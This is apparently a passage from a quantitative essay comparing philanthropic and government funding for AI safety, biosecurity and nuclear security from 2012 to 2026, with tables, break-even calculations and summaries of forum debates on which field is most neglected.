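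Government institutes have larger budgets. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for a taskforce on advanced AI. That exceeded McAleese's total for 2024, but he described the taskforce's work as communication, international coordination and regulation, so most of the money would fall outside his count. Britain's AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Adding the whole fund to Manifund's table would therefore count some private money twice.

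*A Genealogy of AI Safety* claims that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". That is plausible for 2023 if the whole £100 million Britain announced that year is counted at once, since the three main donors gave about $80 million. It is less likely for 2025, when governments would have had to spend more than $566 million on comparable work to stay ahead. The data behind the claim also look incomplete. The same analysis puts grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, at roughly $1 million, but Open Philanthropy made a single $2.6 million grant for it in November 2023.

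## How the ranking of the three fields changed

In 2017, AI safety received much less money than nuclear security by any published count. By 2025, it received many times as much as nuclear security from donors. On estimates that also include a discounted share of government money, AI safety was still more neglected than either biosecurity or nuclear security in 2025. On those estimates, biosecurity received twenty times as much as AI safety in 2020, but less than twice as much in 2025. The guesses about government money could easily be wrong by more than the remaining gap.

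### The estimates side by side

In this table, P is philanthropic spending, D is spending from any source on direct work on the risk, T is total spending, and Q is total spending adjusted for quality. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and a dash means there is no comparable estimate.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | 5,600 T (US civilian programmes) | 31 P |
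| 2015 | 4 P | – | 30 P |
| 2017 | 9 D (forecast) | – | 47 P (average for 2014 to 2020) |
| 2020 | 50 D | 1,000 Q | 34 P; 1,000 to 10,000 Q |
| 2022 | 220 to 300 D | – | – |
| 2023 | 80 P; 114 D | – | 32 P |
| 2024 | 111 P (including 10 from the US government) | 80,000 to 130,000 T; 1,000 P for all outbreaks; 43 P for catastrophic risks | 10,000 T; 1,000 Q; 30 to 35 P |
| 2025 | 566 P | – | – |
| 2026 | 1,850 P (planned); up to 1,000 D | 1,000 to 10,000 Q; under 100 D | – |

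Which spending is counted affects the estimate less for AI safety than for the other two fields, because most of the AI safety money counted comes from donors and pays for direct work. In biosecurity and nuclear security, the quality-adjusted total is at least 20 times narrow philanthropic spending.

The table also does not reliably show how biosecurity spending changed, because its only quality-adjusted figures are Gregory Lewis's guess from 2020 and a wider range that Benjamin Todd gave in 2026 without explaining it.

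### The ranking by philanthropic spending

Only AI safety and nuclear security have enough philanthropic figures for a comparison over time.

| Year | AI safety ($ million) | Nuclear security ($ million) | AI safety as a multiple of nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | 47 | 0.2 |
| 2020 | 50 | 34 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 80 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 111 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 566 | 32 | 18 |

The first ratio is a little too high because the $9 million includes about $2 million of company research. Without that research, AI safety had $7 million, or 15% of the nuclear average. The database of peace and security grants gives a higher nuclear total for 2017 alone, $72.9 million, which would lower the percentage to about 10%.

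The last ratio is also uncertain. It uses Christian Ruhl's estimate of the nuclear funding that remained after the MacArthur Foundation left, because no newer total was available. If the new joint fund raised nuclear funding to $40 million, the ratio would be 14. The AI figure also covers more kinds of work than the figure for 2024. If AI giving did double or triple in 2025, it would be $220 million to $330 million under Stephen McAleese's narrower definition, or 7 to 10 times Ruhl's nuclear estimate.

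AI safety funding probably caught up with nuclear security funding around 2020, before MacArthur announced its departure. The later gap comes mostly from growth in AI safety funding. If nuclear philanthropy had stayed at its average of $47 million, AI safety would still have received 12 times as much in 2025.

Biosecurity's rank depends on which grants count. Philanthropic funding for work on all outbreaks is $1 billion, almost twice the AI safety total for 2025, but the part specifically for catastrophic risks is $43 million, a thirteenth of the AI total. The narrower figure is more comparable to the AI total, which excludes most spending on ordinary software safety. On that basis, donors now spend far more on AI safety than on biosecurity and nuclear security combined, and those two fields are about equally neglected.

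### The ranking by quality-adjusted spending

In 2020, AI safety had $50 million and biosecurity had $1 billion after Lewis's adjustment, 20 times as much. 80,000 Hours estimated at the time that nuclear security had $1 billion to $10 billion, or 20 to 200 times as much as AI safety.

For 2025, the AI safety figure of $566 million is a little over half of Lewis's $1 billion for biosecurity. Todd's upper estimate of $1 billion for AI alignment and control would make the two fields equal. If biosecurity instead gets $3.2 billion, the middle of Todd's range on a logarithmic scale, it gets 3 to 6 times as much as AI safety. At the top of the range, $10 billion, it gets 10 to 18 times as much. Benjamin Hilton's guess for nuclear security is $1 billion, the same as Lewis's for biosecurity.

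Nobody has adjusted the AI safety figures for quality. Thomas Larsen, who estimated AI safety spending for 2022, thought much of the money might have achieved very little. If only half of the $566 million were counted as useful, the total would fall to $283 million, and biosecurity would again be about 3.5 times as crowded as AI safety.

A consistent adjustment could also raise the AI total. Most of Lewis's $1 billion comes from ordinary biosecurity programmes that happen to help against the worst pandemics, and the AI counts include almost nothing comparable. Giving the same partial credit to general research on reliable software, computer security at AI companies, or the work of technology regulators might add hundreds of millions of dollars. A properly adjusted figure could therefore be higher or lower than $566 million.

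### Which assumptions can reverse the order

The next table starts from $566 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1 billion each for biosecurity and nuclear security, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | AI safety ($ million) | Biosecurity ($ million) | Nuclear security ($ million) | Most crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Biosecurity and nuclear |
| Count only donors, with all outbreak work | 566 | 1,000 | 32 | Biosecurity |
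| Count only donors, with catastrophic risks only | 566 | 43 | 32 | AI safety |
| Halve the weight of general and government work | 566 | 550 | 520 | AI safety, narrowly |
| Add company safety teams | 746 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Biosecurity and nuclear |
| Use the AI figure for 2020 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Biosecurity and nuclear |
| Use funders' AI plans for 2026 | 1,850 | 1,000 | 1,000 | AI safety |

The ranking depends most on which funders are counted. Leaving out governments, and counting biosecurity grants only if they address catastrophic risks, moves AI safety from the least crowded field to the most crowded, by a factor of 13. Whether that is justified depends on how much government programmes use up the opportunities available to donors.

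A fairly small change in the discount applied to government money can also reverse the ranking. The row that halves the weight of government money still counts $100 million of targeted biosecurity work and $32 million of nuclear philanthropy in full. For biosecurity, the ranking changes when the $80 billion total is given an average weight of about 0.6%, compared with the 1.1% that would produce Lewis's $1 billion. For nuclear security, it changes at about 5%, compared with Hilton's 10%. Nobody knows these weights well enough to rule out the lower values.

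In 2020 the ranking depended much less on how heavily government spending was discounted. Nuclear security would have looked less crowded than AI safety only if an estimator had counted less than 0.2% of the government's $10 billion. AI safety was the least crowded field under almost any estimate that gave government money some weight. Writers who repeat that conclusion today rely on a much more exact estimate of the discount.

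Including spending on company safety teams is unlikely to reverse the order unless their computing is very expensive. McAleese counted about 600 technical AI safety researchers in 2025. If half of them worked at companies, at his earlier figure of $600,000 each, they would add $180 million. Raising the field's total to $1 billion at that rate would take more than 700 company researchers, which is more than he counted in the whole field. But if computing raised the cost to $1.5 million each, 300 researchers would add $450 million, and AI safety spending would match that of the other fields.

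The age of the AI data matters more, because the field has grown so fast. The 2020 figure for AI safety is a twentieth of the biosecurity figure, but the plans for 2026 are almost twice the biosecurity figure. The newest figures also change quickly. In summer 2026, Manifund expected BlueDot Impact to give away $4 million that year. By November, Manifund had raised the forecast to $11 million.

Updating only the AI figure can mislead too, since Lewis's guess of $1 billion for useful biosecurity work is also six years old. If that work grew as fast as American biodefence budgets, which rose 59% between 2019 and 2026, the figure would now be about $1.6 billion. This almost equals the AI total for 2026 if a fifth of the money in funders' mixed budgets goes to other causes. But documented AI giving had reached only about $670 million by early November, so whether AI overtakes biosecurity this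 year on these adjusted figures depends on whether funders carry out their plans.

### Linch's break-even point

A field can be more crowded than another and still be the better place for an extra dollar. In the discussion that Rockwell started in 2023, Linch worked out how much money AI safety would need before biosecurity became equally attractive. Let m be how many times more valuable AI safety is on scale and solvability combined. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields when

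m / AI spending = 1 / biosecurity spending

so the break-even level of AI spending is m times biosecurity spending. Linch used $1 billion for biosecurity, which puts the break-even level at $10 billion a year if m is 10 and $100 billion if m is 100. Some people put m much higher still, but Linch had looked into their arguments and did not find them convincing.

Current figures give a wide range of answers, mainly because of the uncertainty about biosecurity:

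| Biosecurity spending | Break-even AI spending if m = 10 | Break-even AI spending if m = 100 | Advantage of an AI dollar in 2025, m = 10 | Advantage of an AI dollar under 2026 plans, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | 1.8 times | 0.5 times |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | 18 times | 5 times |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | 177 times | 54 times |

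With m at 100, the advantages in the last two columns are ten times as large. At Linch's original $1 billion for biosecurity, AI safety remains the better choice for a donor even if funders give all the $1.85 billion they plan for 2026, but its advantage falls from 200 times at the old figure of $50 million to 5 times.

In the $100 million row, biosecurity comes out ahead in 2026 if m is 10. This row includes only the biosecurity work that seems most effective against the worst pandemics, so m should be estimated for that work alone.

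Linch set an earlier threshold for choosing a career. With m at 10 and AI safety at $1 billion, he thought a talented generalist with a "moderate comparative advantage" in biosecurity should choose biosecurity. That is hard to justify using his own numbers. With equal spending in both fields, AI work is still ten times as valuable, so the person would need to be about ten times as productive in biosecurity. A trained virologist who knows no machine learning might be that much more productive, but most generalists would not be.

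He also warned that biosecurity spending might not stay at $1 billion. The break-even date is even harder to predict. Funders with figures for both years expect to give about 2.5 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. If the total kept growing at that rate from $1.85 billion, it would pass $10 billion in a little under two years. But funders are unlikely to all keep increasing their giving that fast. The Astralis Foundation, for example, plans to grant $100 million in 2027, the same amount it hoped to raise for 2026, according to Manifund.

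### Grilo's ratio of nearly 60 million

In 2024, Vasco Grilo estimated that AI poses nearly 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar of existing spending as nuclear war does, a far larger ratio than Linch's factors of 10 and 100. Almost all of Grilo's ratio comes from his estimates of the two risks rather than from the difference in spending.

Grilo began with a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, of a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. That is about 1.31% a year. He then simulated how many weapons such a war would involve, how many would hit cities and how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 4.22% of cases, the soot blocked so much sunlight that the world could not grow enough food for everyone, even if people shared it equally and wasted none at home. He put the chance that such a famine would end humanity at one in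 a million:

annual extinction risk = 1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

He combined this with an even lower estimate from the history of deaths in wars, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, by taking their geometric mean. The result was 5.9 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 1 in 170 billion. For AI he guessed 1 in 100,000 a year. He put spending at $4.04 billion for nuclear risk and $114 million for AI, counting donors and company safety teams. The full calculation is

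(10⁻⁵ / 5.93 × 10⁻¹²) × ($4,040 million / $114 million) = 1.69 million × 35.4 = 59.8 million

The weakest step in the calculation is the one that makes the nuclear risk so small. Grilo put the chance of extinction at one in a million because a mammal species typically lasts about a million years. That is the chance in an ordinary year, but he applied it to a year of worldwide famine. He thought his figure was compatible with a guess by the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the risk at 0.001% to 0.01% for a war that produced almost twice as much soot. But using the top of Oman's range would raise that part of the calculation a hundredfold, and the final nuclear estimate tenfold because of the geometric mean. The ratio would then be about 6 million.

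Different risk estimates reduce Grilo's ratio much further. The older 80,000 Hours profile put the existential risk from nuclear war at no more than about 0.1%, including indirect effects, and Hilton put the risk from AI at around 10%. If both estimates cover about a century, AI is only 100 times as risky, and with Grilo's spending figures the ratio falls from 60 million to about 3,500. Raising AI spending to $1.85 billion and changing nothing else only lowers the ratio to 3.7 million, so it depends much more on the risk estimates than on budgets. The lower ratio isn't a direct correction of Grilo's estimate, because he used extinction risk, and existential risk is a broader category.

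Risk per dollar also doesn't measure how much good another dollar does. Grilo thought nuclear work would have to be implausibly more solvable than AI work to offset his ratio, but he guessed that the best AI grants were "much less" than 59.8 million times as cost-effective. Work on nuclear war has indirect benefits, and he expected AI to become far less neglected over the next few decades.

Grilo later switched from extinction risk per dollar to expected deaths per dollar, and then found it unclear whether AI was more pressing than nuclear war. Under the new measure, a war that kills a billion people matters a great deal even if humanity survives. Hilton's estimate implies a little over a million expected deaths a year from nuclear war, or about 260 per million dollars of Grilo's nuclear total. Grilo's 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction from AI implies 80,000 expected deaths a year in a population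 of 8 billion. That was about 700 per million dollars when AI safety had $114 million, but about 140 at its 2025 funding of $566 million.

On these mixed figures, growth in AI funding is enough to rank nuclear war ahead of AI. The comparison leaves out AI disasters that would kill many people without causing extinction, and it uses a nuclear estimate that Grilo might reject. If we instead use Hilton's 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and assume it would kill everyone, the AI figure is about 14,000 deaths per million dollars, more than 50 times the nuclear figure. People who disagree about which field needs more money may therefore agree on the budgets and disagree mostly about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

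### When AI safety stops being neglected

Jackson Wagner used the campaign against climate change as his standard for a problem that is no longer neglected, and also pointed to American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such efforts consist of thousands of projects, including backup plans in case the main approach fails, and many of the people involved do not think of their jobs as altruistic. By this standard, which implies spending hundreds of billions of dollars, even the $1.85 billion that AI funders plan for 2026 is at least a hundred times too small.

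For AI safety to count as non-neglected, Wagner also wanted the world to be at least plausibly on track to solve the problem. Another commenter went further and wanted promising solutions to be ready in time. Eli Rose objected that neglectedness should describe the resources that go to a problem, and that the chance of success belongs under solvability. His view fits the k/R rule better, because a field can have plenty of money and still be likely to fail, and another donation may then achieve very little.

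Other possible thresholds are based on the number of people. One commenter gave 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of a clear answer, without endorsing it. That is about 14 times McAleese's count for 2025.

Carl Shulman cared less about how much attention a field received than about whether that attention led to action. He pointed out that COVID-19 had killed huge numbers of people and dominated the news, yet engineered pandemics remained "off the radar". The Biden administration had asked Congress for a pandemic prevention programme much like those effective altruists had recommended, and Congress had rejected it as a low priority. Shulman thought AI safety had always received more media coverage than its small workforce would suggest, and that this could continue.

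Grilo replied that COVID-19 might have helped indirectly, because more people now worked on pandemics in general and governments might spend more when the next one began. Shulman answered that specialists in the worst risks focus on whole categories of work that others do not attempt. Because this work has its own diminishing returns, having many people work on ordinary outbreaks does not necessarily use up its opportunities.

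Shulman suggested looking for two changes in AI: more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, and governments putting safety ahead of conflicting goals, such as winning a race to build powerful systems. McAleese's later count of 1,100 people suggests that the first has happened. A spending total can't show whether the second has, because a government could fund a large research institute and still refuse to slow the race.

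Michael Dickens, in a report on CEA's forum, chose to study policy advocacy over technical AI safety research mainly because he found advocacy much more neglected. This difference between kinds of work helps explain why informed people can disagree about how neglected the whole field is. A researcher competing with many applicants for a technical post may think the field is crowded, while someone campaigning for new laws may have few colleagues. Another commenter in Rockwell's discussion expected the argument to shift from how much attention the field gets to how competent that attention is, as it has in climate policy.

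### The 2026 ranking by 80,000 Hours

Todd accepts that AI risks have become less neglected, but he still puts them at the top. In its 2026 article, 80,000 Hours lists loss of control of advanced AI, use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics as the three most pressing problems, "nearly tied". Great power conflict is in the next group, with factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. Nuclear war is not listed separately, although a war between great powers is the most likely way a large nuclear exchange would start.

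The near tie is hard to reconcile with the spending chart in the same article, where AI alignment and control gets $1 billion and catastrophic pandemics get $10 billion. If returns are logarithmic and those figures are right, pandemics must be ten times as promising as AI on scale and solvability combined for the two to tie. Todd calls pandemics "unusually solvable", but he thinks AI is the larger risk. The tie makes more sense if he is counting only the under $100 million that goes to the most effective pandemic work. AI then has at least ten times as much money, and would tie with pandemics if it were ten times as promising on scale and solvability. Todd doesn't show how he weighed these figures, so this is only one possible explanation.

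He cites Metaculus forecasts of a 13.7% chance that pandemics or biological weapons will reduce the world's population by a tenth before 2100, compared with 10.8% for nuclear war and 2.2% for climate change. The first two figures are close, but he argues that the worst pandemic would be far deadlier than the worst nuclear war, because a highly infectious weapon could in theory kill over 99% of people, while an all-out nuclear war would probably leave more than half of humanity alive.

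Todd also claims that pandemic risks are "far more neglected" than nuclear war or climate change, but he gives spending figures only for climate. 80,000 Hours' figures for nuclear war don't support the claim. Hilton's adjusted total for nuclear war is $1 billion, and Todd's range for pandemics is $1 billion to $10 billion. The gap is larger in philanthropy, where nuclear security is the more neglected field, with about $30 million compared with $1 billion for pandemics. Todd's case for ranking pandemics higher is stronger if it relies on the size of the worst outcomes and the practical measures available.

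For the same reason, AI becoming less neglected wouldn't be enough on its own for 80,000 Hours to move it down the list. Todd instead suggests that some people look for newer problems that are as neglected now as AI safety was in 2015. His examples include gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds, which he says only a handful of people work on.

### Arguments for moving back to biosecurity or nuclear security

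The clearest recent argument for moving workers from AI safety to biosecurity is in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), where Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that a number of generalists in AI safety should probably switch. She estimated existential risk at 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology, but thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had more straightforward work to do, such as detecting pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment.

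Her conclusion depends on counting biosecurity spending narrowly. The midpoints of her ranges make the risk from AI 12.5 times as large as the biological risk. If the two problems are equally solvable, and spending is $566 million on AI and Lewis's $1 billion on biosecurity, an extra dollar for AI is 22 times as valuable as one for biosecurity. With only the $43 million that donors give specifically for catastrophic biological risks, an extra dollar is almost equally valuable in either field, and her belief that biosecurity is easier to improve would then favour switching to it. However, this calculation uses money, while her advice was about people, and nobody has published a headcount for catastrophic biosecurity comparable to McAleese's for AI.

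Cotra said that biosecurity was not her field and that she largely took the risk figures from a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose team she was encouraging people to join. The figures seem to include people using AI to make biological weapons, but not an AI system using such weapons to seize power. Biological defences could help against that too, so she thought the comparison slightly favoured AI.

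Eli Lifland questioned whether the two percentages captured what was at stake. He argued that AI might also determine how good the future is if humanity survives, or allow a small group to seize power, and that this was a reason to work on the technology most likely to shape everything else. Cotra agreed that this was a strong reason for people who cared about those questions and were suited to them. But she replied that most generalists in AI safety worked on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, for which comparing risks was fair. David Thorstad objected that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology, and Snyder-Beattie answered with the example of mirror life. If Thorstad is right, the low spending on catastrophic biosecurity may be justified, and Cotra's calculation loses its largest input.

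*AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more people work on it* makes a similar case for switching, but says that biosecurity already has a clear plan and available funding. It says the field lacks people who can run a large project on their own, even without a background in biology. The writer thinks the next three to five such people who are undecided should choose biosecurity over AI. This argument supports moving a few entrepreneurs and almost opposes moving donors. But while new organisations may have enough money to start, a worldwide stockpile of respirators would still need billions that no private funder is offering.

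Some AI safety funders already support biosecurity, so donors can move money there without leaving the AI safety field. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact has published a list of ten projects it would like people to take on, all in biosecurity. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start such projects. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed a head of biological resilience within its AI programme. If this continues, part of the growth in "AI safety" spending will also make biosecurity less neglected, and a count that assigns each funder to one field will not show the change.

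The case for nuclear security relies more on recruiting new donors. Longview Philanthropy says in its account of 2025 on CEA's forum that its nuclear team organised a meeting to revive nuclear philanthropy. The meeting was for philanthropists, including signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Recruiting donors who would not otherwise have funded AI safety avoids having to choose between the two fields.

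However, one commenter on the EA Forum doubted that the nuclear field urgently needed money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent $19.5 million in 2022 and took in $14 million, but its net assets of $79 million could cover a deficit of that size for about 14 years. This example is weak evidence about the rest of the field, because a large organisation's savings do not help a small research group that has lost its main funder.

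Few of the large AI donors seem to have changed direction so far. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three themed grant rounds, worth $2 million to $4 million each, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.
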